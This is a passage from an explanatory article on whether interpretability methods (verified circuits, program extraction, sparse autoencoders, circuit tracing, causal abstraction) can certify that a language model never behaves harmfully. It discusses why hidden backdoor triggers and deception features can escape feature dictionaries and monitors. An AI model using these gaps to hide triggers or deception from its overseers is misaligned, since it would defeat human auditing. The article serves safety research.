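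The search had not produced a small exact circuit, so Somani built one for quotes, replacing two attention heads with programs that use the tokens and their order to choose which positions to read. Somani first retrained the whole model to work with the programs. It answered correctly, but removing both programs no longer changed any answer, because the model was using another route. Somani then trained only the weights that carry the programs' output and froze everything else, so that training could not create a new route around the programs.

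The final circuit needs only one of the two programs. It has three edges, running from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the program, and then to the output. It passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

The proof covers the circuit Somani built, but most of the model lies outside it. Before Somani inserted any programs, the model without the two original heads was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it already had another way to get most of them right. The finished model was also right on all 1,280, but Somani established this by running it. Running the model is enough to check a finite list of prompts, apart from rounding errors, and doesn't require a circuit.

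These checks also rule out only a very narrow behaviour. They compare only the scores of the two quotation marks, so the model could score an insult above both and still pass. A solver found that the circuit gives the wrong answer on an input outside the 1,280 prompts.

The same kind of solver is good at refuting explanations. In another experiment, Somani fitted a program to a quote circuit from Gao and colleagues' sparse models, and the two gave the same output on every example used to choose the program. The solver then found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the circuit gave a single quotation mark and the program gave a double one.

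### Running the explanation instead

If an explanation is complete enough to perform the network's task, people could run it instead of the network. They would then not need to bound the part of the network that the explanation leaves out, because that part would no longer be running. For instance, replacing the model that has the rare trigger with a program that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ removes the trigger, even if nobody knew it was there. But it also removes any useful behaviour that the program leaves out.

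Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to do this automatically in *Opening the AI black box*. They used a method called MIPS to turn small recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, carrying a hidden state from each step to the next. MIPS trains the smallest network it can find for a task, simplifies the weights, and checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters that could represent bits or whole numbers. It then writes the network's update rule as a lookup table and searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table.

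In the network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS interprets as two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The program it found uses the addition method people learn at school, in base 2. If $c$ and $d$ are the next two input bits and $b$ is the carry, the program sets the new digit to $b \oplus c \oplus d$ and the new carry to 1 when $b + c + d > 1$.

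Michaud and colleagues translated the program into Dafny, a language with tools for proving programs correct, and proved that it adds every pair of 10-bit numbers correctly. The network itself had only passed tests on batches of 65,536 samples, and there are about a million possible pairs. The proof doesn't cover the network, because nobody proved that the program and the network always agree. Someone who runs the program instead of the network doesn't need a proof that they agree.

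MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, all simple operations on lists of 10 or 20 numbers or bits. It sometimes failed because noise in the hidden states put wrong entries in the lookup table. It also failed when the network stored information as continuous quantities, as in the tasks that involve finding the most frequent number so far. Both problems seem likely to be worse in a language model, although Michaud and colleagues suggest ways to reduce them.

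A program can also make it possible to prove things about inputs of any length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP, a small language of counting programs that captures much of what transformers can learn. One such program checks whether brackets balance by counting the opening and closing brackets and checking whether the closing count ever exceeds the opening count. The verifier can try to prove that every string one program accepts is also accepted by a second program, which could define safe behaviour. The general problem is undecidable, so no such tool can always succeed, but learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total on each of the paper's benchmarks.

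Jiang and colleagues learn their programs from examples of strings to accept and reject, not from a transformer's weights. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised transformers. A proof about a learned program therefore applies to a system that runs that program, but not to a transformer trained on the same examples.

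## Sparse features and the error they leave out

To find a circuit, researchers have to start from a task, which is a problem when the behaviour they fear has never appeared in a test. A list of everything the model can represent would avoid this problem. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 that researchers could check every feature on such a list and become confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone.

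This check can rule out a behaviour only if four conditions hold. The model's computation must consist entirely of features, and the dictionary must contain all of them. Each label must describe what its feature responds to on every input, including inputs nobody has looked at. The model must also be unable to carry out the harmful behaviour without using a feature whose label looks harmful.

### Whether a model consists of features

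In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and found thousands of fairly interpretable features. They took no position on whether models are composed of features or features are just a convenient description. The distinction hardly matters for many uses of interpretability, but a complete list of features fully describes a model only if the model contains nothing else.

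There is good evidence that language models represent many things as directions. The "strong feature hypothesis", as critics call it, is the much bolder claim that models represent everything this way and that each direction has a simple meaning. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) points to some apparent exceptions, including circular representations that need more than one direction, found in two language models.

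A system can also behave as if it followed a rule that it doesn't represent anywhere. The calendar function that treats every fourth year as a leap year gets 1900 wrong. Its parts include a division by four, but none of them represents 1900 or making a mistake.

A unit can also have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues imagine a neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model has to split its probability among three tokens whenever A is absent, and its average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. This is partly why they stopped trying to build language models whose neurons each have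 a single meaning and instead used autoencoders, whose squared-error loss doesn't necessarily have the same problem.

### Finding all of them

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models. The autoencoder rebuilds an activation $x$ as $\hat x$, a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength $f_i(x)$. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

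$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big].$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most of the strengths at zero.

Training with this loss tends to leave out rare features. If a feature's direction appears with strength $a$ in a fraction $p$ of the activations, leaving it out adds only about $pa^2$ to the average error, which is almost nothing for a feature that appears once in a billion tokens.

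Training also leaves out weak features, however common they are. For a single feature of strength $a$, rebuilt at strength $f$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the sparsity penalty. The loss is smallest when $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder underestimates the strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero for any feature weaker than that. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders systematically underestimate feature strengths and think this does significant harm.

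"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the paper found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. It also found that the chance of a concept having its own feature passes 50% roughly when the concept's frequency in the text is a little below one divided by the number of live features, meaning features that are ever active. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

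Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's entries were active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the other 65% or so never were. If Amodei's count of over 30 million features refers to this dictionary, it includes those inactive entries, and the share of his billion concepts found so far would be closer to 1% than 3%. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Finding the rest with their methods would take far more computing power than training the model did.

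The frequency rule suggests that hidden triggers are especially hard to find with an autoencoder. If a trigger phrase never appears in the autoencoder's training text, its frequency is zero, and the rule gives no dictionary size at which we should expect a feature for it.

A dictionary can sometimes express a concept it has no feature for. For example, it might represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". This helps reconstruction but makes it harder to check the list of features for dangerous concepts, because a dangerous concept could also be a combination of features that look harmless individually. It is also unclear whether there is a definite list to complete, since one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

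### What the labels cover

Templeton and colleagues checked four of their feature labels by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations of each feature. The text was almost always about the Golden Gate Bridge when that feature was strongly active, but was sometimes about other bridges or San Francisco landmarks when it was weakly active.

These tests check whether the concept is present when the feature is active. To rule something out, researchers need to show the reverse, that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this much harder to measure.

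A feature can fail to activate because of feature absorption, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) lists among the known problems with sparse autoencoders. A more specific feature activates in some of the cases that a general feature would otherwise cover, and the general feature does not. For example, a feature for threats might be off during blackmail because a separate blackmail feature is on. Anyone monitoring only the threats feature would miss the blackmail.

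The labels for Claude 3 Sonnet also came from text that included none of the chat-formatted dialogues Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model. Many features still responded sensibly to images, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. This is evidence that labels often carry over to new inputs, but it doesn't show that they always do.

### Harm without a harmful feature

Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against reading much into this because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model trained on novels and crime reports should represent deception, and would need to do so to recognise a scam. If the check required a model to have no deception feature, almost every capable model would fail, including honest ones.

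Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested that the eventual claim might be that features for deception play no part in certain circuits. That claim is more sensible, but supporting it requires knowing everything those features connect to, which again means showing that a circuit is complete.

The assumption also fails in the other direction, because a model can do harm by mistake. A medical chatbot that confuses two drugs with similar names could recommend a fatal dose while its active features represent only the drug, the number and the giving of advice. The harm depends on a medical fact that the model has wrong. The check is better suited to deliberate deception, which seems to require some representation of what the other person believes. But a model could learn habits of speech that reliably mislead people without representing that they do.

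### Measuring what is missing

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them how well an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers now mostly report the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar x\|^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores 1. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so they may have left out as much as 35%.

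Another common score puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures the damage. Write $L$ for the model's normal loss at predicting the next token, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ for its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ for its loss when zeros replace the activation. The loss recovered is

$$1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

A high score is easy to get because zeros can damage a model so badly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that GPT-2's normal loss is 3.96 and that the reconstruction increases it by 0.08. If zeros left the model guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, $L_0$ would be 10.8 and the loss recovered would be 98.8%. An autoencoder that increased the loss ten times as much would still score 88%, although the model would then typically give the right token less than half its usual probability.

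In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that reconstruction errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that autoencoders were losing something the model needs. But according to Engels and colleagues, the effect disappeared in two follow-up studies that used random changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. This is probably because later layers are more sensitive to directions in which real activations vary, and a completely random direction mostly misses these. The original comparison is still useful to anyone who wants a bound, because it showed that the size of an error doesn't determine how much it raises the loss.

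Engels and colleagues studied the errors in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and found that they are far from random noise. A linear function of the activation could predict 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Another linear function usually predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared size. Larger dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

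Nonlinear error is the part of the autoencoder's error that a linear function can't predict. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. If this continues, larger dictionaries alone won't remove it. Autoencoders trained only on the nonlinear error produced less interpretable features.

The linear part of the error is less of a problem for a certificate, because researchers could add the linear function to the explanation. This wouldn't help them understand the model, but the transfer rule only requires the explanation to predict the model closely. They would still need a bound on the nonlinear part.

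Narrowing the domain also reduces the error. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers, and these explained 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones of the same size. A certificate could reasonably cover only medical text if something prevents the model from receiving any other input.

### How 99.96% can hide 33%

Delisle and Tan traced another weakness of the variance score to massive activations, which are unusually large values that occur in a few coordinates and at a few positions in a text. These values make attention heads attend to those positions, and they can be so large that most of the variance in a layer lies along a single direction.

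Let $w$ be the share of the variance along this dominant direction. The unexplained fraction then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{along}} + (1 - w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}}.$$

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the dominant direction's share of the variance, $w$, is 99.888%. Out of 10,000 units of variance, that leaves about 11 outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly but missed 33% of the rest, or about 3.7 units. The reported score divides those 3.7 units by all 10,000, so the autoencoder explains 99.96% of the variance. If the error along the dominant direction is negligible, the reported score understates the error outside it by a factor of $1/(1-w)$, about 890 here.

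To correct for this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from each activation, train the autoencoder on what remains, and then add the direction back. The table gives the results for five of their models. The last two columns show how many of the 50 most important features had a match in another training run, before and after the correction.

| Model | Variance along dominant direction | Reported unexplained | Unexplained outside | Unexplained outside, corrected | Top 50 matched | Top 50 matched, corrected |
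|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 92% | 94.5% |

The reported scores can rank models in the wrong order. Gemma-2-9B's reported error is 180 times Qwen's, but Gemma's autoencoder misses a smaller share of the variance outside the dominant direction than Qwen's does.

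The correction helps most in Qwen, where the error outside the dominant direction falls by a third and inserting the reconstruction into the model does 44% less damage. In the other models, the damage falls by 0.6% to 11%. Even after the correction, the autoencoders leave 11% to 28% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Some published dictionaries don't have this problem. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which Engels and colleagues used, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total error, so the problem probably doesn't affect their findings. In Qwen Scope it was typically 99 times higher. That difference nearly vanished when Delisle and Tan left out about 0.8% of activations, the largest ones. Qwen Scope's developers had also left out the largest activations during training, but didn't specify their cutoff. This is reasonable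 when training a dictionary, but a claim about everything the model does has to include the tokens with those activations.

### Important features that don't recur

Delisle and Tan found that GPT-2's most important features were less likely than randomly chosen ones to reappear in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, though we would expect important features to reappear. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, and measured a feature's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set that feature to zero. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

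The cause is again the dominant direction, which an autoencoder can rebuild in many ways. Call the direction $v$, pick any direction $u$ at right angles to it, and take two features

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u.$$

If both have strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $av$. This works for every choice of $u$ and every angle $\theta$ below 90°, so different runs can end up with different pairs. In real dictionaries, dozens of features contribute to the sum. Delisle and Tan used TopK autoencoders, which allow up to 64 active features and don't penalise their strengths, so training doesn't favour one exact solution over another.

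The same cancellation makes these features look important. With $\theta = 80°$, removing both features leaves a squared error of $a^2$, but removing one leaves about $8.3a^2$, because nothing then cancels its partner's $u$ part. Most of the damage that ablation measures therefore comes from how the autoencoder split the direction. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction, they still got 88% to 100% of the damage in four of the models.

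A penalty on total strength fixes much of the problem, because a single feature along $v$ needs strength $a$, while the pair needs $a/\cos\theta$ in total, or 5.8 times as much at 80°. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of matched features in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. Reconstruction error therefore gives very little information about whether a dictionary's most important features are stable.

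For existing dictionaries, researchers can leave out of the ranking any features that partly point along the dominant direction. The 50 most important remaining features have matches 77.5% to 96% of the time and are somewhat more useful for controlling the model. In a test that edited five features to switch a verb between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from zero to 9% in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B.

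The correction helps much less across the whole dictionary. In most models, a third to a half or more of all features still have no match in another run. More training might help, since Delisle and Tan made only about 16 passes through their data. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity between runs kept rising for over 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged while features from different runs are barely more alike than chance.

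This is a serious problem for checking features one by one. If a second run would produce thousands of different features, finding no deception feature in one dictionary is weak evidence about the model. A proved bound on the reconstruction error would avoid this problem, because it would hold for that dictionary regardless of what another run found.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

The autoencoders discussed so far describe one layer at a time. To follow a computation through a whole model, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts each MLP layer's output using sparse features that read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. Replacing the real MLPs with these predictions gives a "replacement model" made largely of features.

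The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so it was harder than average text. This is impressive for a model with all its MLPs replaced, but it also means the explanation failed to match the model's prediction on half of these prompts. Small errors in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones.

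To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, each holding the difference between an MLP's actual output at one position and the output the features predict. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The resulting model matches the original model's output exactly, and they draw it as a graph of how tokens, features and error nodes influence one another and the output.

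The match is exact because the error nodes contain whatever the features leave out. No arrows lead into these nodes, so the graph doesn't show what caused the error or how it would change on another prompt. It also doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues stress that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. They test this by changing features and checking whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects generally agree, with some deviations.

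If we explain the model with the rare trigger as outputting $|x_1 - x_2|$, the error node is exactly zero on almost every input, and the graphs for those inputs look perfect. At $(1, 1)$ the error node is 1 and accounts for the whole output, and we could not have predicted this from the other graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to an error node. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

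Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from a feature and 25% from an error node, and that feature gets two-thirds of its own input from tokens and one-third from another error node. The replacement score is $0.75 \times \tfrac23 = 50\%$. The completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times \tfrac23}{1 + 0.75} \approx 71\%.$$

It is higher because it counts the part of each step that the features explain, even if an error enters at an earlier step. Researchers usually simplify the graph before reading it. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by 20%.

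These scores help readers decide how far to trust a graph of something the model did. Each score describes only one prompt, so the scores can't establish what the model will never do.

### From an error score to a bound

A certificate would need a proved limit on how large the reconstruction error can get anywhere in the domain, and the variance scores don't provide one.

The type of autoencoder affects how small the bound can be. O'Neill and colleagues use a JumpReLU autoencoder, in which a feature has strength zero until its input reaches a threshold $\theta_i$ and then jumps to $\theta_i$. Two almost identical activations on either side of the threshold therefore have reconstructions that differ by $\theta_i$, so at least one of their errors must be $\theta_i/2$ or more. No proof can give a smaller bound on a domain where that feature switches on. TopK autoencoders can have similar jumps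 when one feature replaces another among the 64 strongest. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder has no jumps, and its error is piecewise linear, which suits existing verifiers.

Another option is to leave the autoencoder in the model permanently, so that the reconstruction error becomes part of the system. For GPT-2, this would raise the loss by 0.08. But someone would still have to verify the later layers, and a dictionary of 3,072 features with 64 active allows more than $10^{133}$ combinations, so checking each feature on its own would cover almost none of them.

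Ladner and Althoff computed worst-case bounds only for small boxes of activations. A certificate for a whole domain would need bounds that stay useful on a much larger set.

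## Causal abstraction as a stand-in for the network

A dictionary of features lists a network's parts but doesn't explain how they work together. Causal abstraction instead matches the network to a complete algorithm. If the match were exact, people could ask safety questions about the algorithm, which is short enough to read.

### Intervening, then translating

Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the values of the network's neurons into values for the algorithm's variables. An intervention $i$ fixes some of the neurons at chosen values, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Write $L_i$ and $H_{\omega(i)}$ for the states that result. *Causal Abstraction* requires that

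$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed } i.$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary runs. In a stricter version, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and $\tau$ does not depend on any neurons left over.

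Suppose the task is to add three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, each from 0 to 9. The proposed algorithm computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. The network has two hidden neurons, $u = a + b$ and $v = c$, and outputs $u + v$. A researcher matches $S$ with $u$ and tries an interchange intervention, with $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base input and $(4, 5, 6)$ as the source. In the algorithm, the researcher sets $S$ to its source value, $4 + 5 = 9$, and the output is $9 + 3 = 12$. In the network, the researcher sets $u$ to its source value, also 9, while $v$ stays at 3, and the output is again 12.

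A second network has $u = a + c$ and $v = b$. It also gets every sum right, but its $u is not the sum of the first two numbers. The same intervention sets $u$ to 10 and leaves $v$ at 2, so the output is again 12, by coincidence. The source $(4, 5, 9)$ exposes the difference, because the algorithm still gives 12 but the network gives $13 + 2 = 15$.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Over all one million pairs of base and source, the first network scores 100% and the second scores 6.7%, although ordinary testing could not have distinguished the two networks.

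### What an exact match would settle

An exact abstraction over the whole domain would settle any question that the algorithm's variables can express. For example, the first network can never output more than 27, because $S$ is at most 18 and $c$ is at most 9. But if $\tau$ keeps only a language model's highest-scoring token, even an exact abstraction couldn't rule out the other tokens that a chatbot might sample.

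*Causal Abstraction* treats abstract interpretation, the theory behind many verifiers, as a special case of its framework. But a sound verifier rule only has to compute a set that contains the true result, so a loose rule is still safe. Causal abstraction requires the algorithm's result to equal the network's, and an algorithm that is slightly wrong can be wrong in either direction.

The condition is also stronger than necessary for a certificate. The transfer rule compares only ordinary outputs, and the algorithm correctly predicts the second network's output on all 1,000 inputs. The algorithm could therefore support a certificate for that network with $\delta = 0$, despite the score of 6.7%.

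On a very small domain, people can check exactness by testing every case. *Causal Abstraction* does this for a handmade network that takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. With three shapes there are 81 inputs. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair. There are 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for replacing one variable and 531,441 for replacing both. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

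For larger networks, researchers test a sample. Consider a third network, which has the same $u$ and $v$ as the first but outputs

$$u + v + 72\,\rho(u + v - 26),$$

where $\rho$ is ReLU. The extra term is zero unless $u = 18$ and $v = 9$, so the network adds correctly except on $(9, 9, 9)$, where it outputs 99. Its interchange intervention accuracy is 99.9%, and a test on 500 random pairs has about a 61% chance of finding no failure at all. So the network with the score of 99.9% breaks the limit of 27, and the one with 6.7% never does. A score of 98% on sampled pairs would settle nothing about the pairs that nobody tested.

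### Maximum or average

Few algorithms match a trained network exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define how far off one can be. Leaving aside how inputs are translated, their first definition takes the worst case over every allowed intervention $i$ and every input $x$:

$$\max_{i,\,x}\; d\big(\tau(L_i(x)),\, H_{\omega(i)}(x)\big) \le \alpha,$$

where $d$ is a distance that the researcher chooses. If $d$ measures the difference in output and the allowed interventions include doing nothing, a proved $\alpha$ can serve as the $\delta$ in the transfer rule.

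Beckers and colleagues also give versions that use probabilities. One takes the worst intervention but averages the error over inputs. Another also averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For the third network, if the only allowed interventions are changes to $S$, the maximum error is 72. Averaging over inputs reduces it to 7.2, because with $u$ fixed at 18 only a tenth of inputs have $c = 9$. Averaging over random interventions as well, as interchange intervention accuracy does, reduces it to 0.072.

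Beckers and colleagues have good reason to average, because they are mainly interested in scientific models, and the point of an abstraction is often to leave out rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't need to consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest, although that could produce the same average. But a certificate has to cover the rare cases too.

They also prove a bound on how errors combine. Suppose an algorithm exactly abstracts a simplified network, and the real network is always within $\alpha$ of the simplified one. The algorithm is then within $k\alpha$ of the real network, where $k$ is the largest factor by which $\tau$ magnifies differences between the two networks. This magnification can be a serious problem when the algorithm's variables are true or false. If $\tau$ maps activations above 0.5 to 1 (true) and the rest to 0 (false), then 0.499 and 0.501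 differ by 0.002 but their translated values differ by 1, so $k$ is at least 500.

### Almost any algorithm fits almost any network

A network may spread one variable across many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function $\phi$ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates between base and source, and then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to get back to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ until the network's outputs under these interventions match the algorithm's. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to rotations or similar linear maps.

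Even if we only allow rotations of the activations, several algorithms can match the same network. Suppose a network's hidden neurons copy $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its output is their sum. If we rotate the activations so that one axis points along $a + b$ and swap that coordinate between two inputs, the network matches the algorithm that adds $a$ and $b$ first, for every pair of inputs. Other rotations match the algorithms that start with $b + c$ or $a + c$. The network adds all three numbers in one step, so none of these algorithms describes it better than the others. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exactness shows that two models agree under interventions, but not where the network represents each variable.

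Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep all the information about the input and, for each possible output, have some activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so $\phi$ can itself compute whatever the algorithm would compute from that input, and $\phi^{-1}$ can supply activations that produce the required answer.

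Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. With a flexible nonlinear $\phi$, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer $\phi$ scored almost perfectly at every step they tested.

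They found something similar in small networks trained to decide whether two pairs of vectors both match or both differ. With linear maps, the accuracy for two of the algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find in earlier layers. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps. One algorithm stayed at about 50% whichever map they used, probably because their $\phi$ was too small to learn the right function.

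A perfect score on sampled pairs can't show that the algorithm exactly abstracts an untrained model. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the model produces its normal output. An untrained Pythia model can't do the task, so it disagrees with the algorithm in these cases. An algorithm can therefore score 100% on sampled interventions without predicting what the model does when there is no intervention.

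The theorem undermines the argument that a high score shows which algorithm the network follows, and that the network will therefore follow it on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names absent from its training data, the accuracy was low. The theorem doesn't weaken a certificate based on a proof, because the transfer rule doesn't depend on $\phi$.

### Restricting the map

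One response is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps followed the model's own ability much more closely than those of nonlinear maps did. Sutter and colleagues think this restriction may be sensible when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear, but they couldn't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

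Some evidence supports the restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have variables with clearly nonlinear representations, so a certificate can't simply rest on the assumption that a large model has none.

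Linear maps can also imitate a proposed variable by linking features that have no causal relation, as *Parasite Features* (2026) describes. In one grammar task, the map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations were too limited for some tasks, but the more flexible linear maps made these false links more likely.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation more strictly, allowing only linear maps that never increase a vector's length. Such a map can't magnify errors, so $k$ in the notation above would be at most 1, which would be useful for a worst-case bound. That bound would still require a proof limiting the error that goes into the map.

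### Axioms from program analysis

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, and causal scrubbing mostly does the same. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose four axioms that also check the intermediate steps. They divide the network into components and match each one with a step of a readable program. Borrowing from abstract interpretation, they use a function $\alpha$ to turn activations into symbols and another, $\gamma$, to turn symbols back into activations. Each axiom allows the program to fail on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs drawn from some distribution.

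The axioms were tested on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. Each input is a formula with up to five variables and ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_3$". The model predicts whether any assignment of true and false values to the variables satisfies every clause. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

The explanation has three steps. The first block of the model parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons check the clauses against some of the 32 possible assignments of true and false. The output layer returns "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons both with decision trees and with simple lists of the assignments that activate each neuron. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the trees and the second for the lists. All figures are 95% confidence upper limits on the error.

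| Axiom | What has to match | Reading clauses | Checking assignments | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The symbols, when the program runs from the start | 0.004% | 18.2% / 30.9% | 1.28% / 0.29% |
| Component equivalence | The symbols, when one step starts from the model's own state | 0.004% | 18.2% / 30.9% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | The model's answer, with every step so far replaced | 4.2% | 1.28% / 0.29% | 1.28% / 0.29% |
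| Component replaceability | The model's answer, with one step replaced | 4.2% | 1.28% / 0.29% | 0.43% |

The lists describe the neurons much less accurately than the trees but predict the model's answer better, probably because a program that checks all 32 assignments is always right and the model nearly always is. The 0.29% disagreement rate is close to the model's error rate of 0.24%, so most of the disagreements are probably the model's mistakes. A program that always answers correctly would pass the check even though the model got about 1,900 of its 800,000 test formulas wrong, so passing the check doesn't rule out such mistakes.

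The errors also depend on what counts as a match. On the test formulas, the first step had no mismatches when "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counted as the same clause as "$x_1$ or $x_0$", but its mismatch rate was up to 84.9% when the order had to match. For another model, which adds numbers modulo 113, one step failed on every input when Palumbo and colleagues rounded its values to one decimal place. It matched on every input when they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation. Treating such states as equal is reasonable for understanding the model, but it makes the check on the internal steps less demanding.

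Checking each component separately isn't enough, because the errors can add up. If a program has 100 steps and each fails on a different 1% of inputs, the whole program could fail on every input. This is why Palumbo and colleagues also test the steps in sequence. If every component matched its part of the network on every input in the domain, the whole program would match too, just as a chain of sound rules in a verifier is itself sound.

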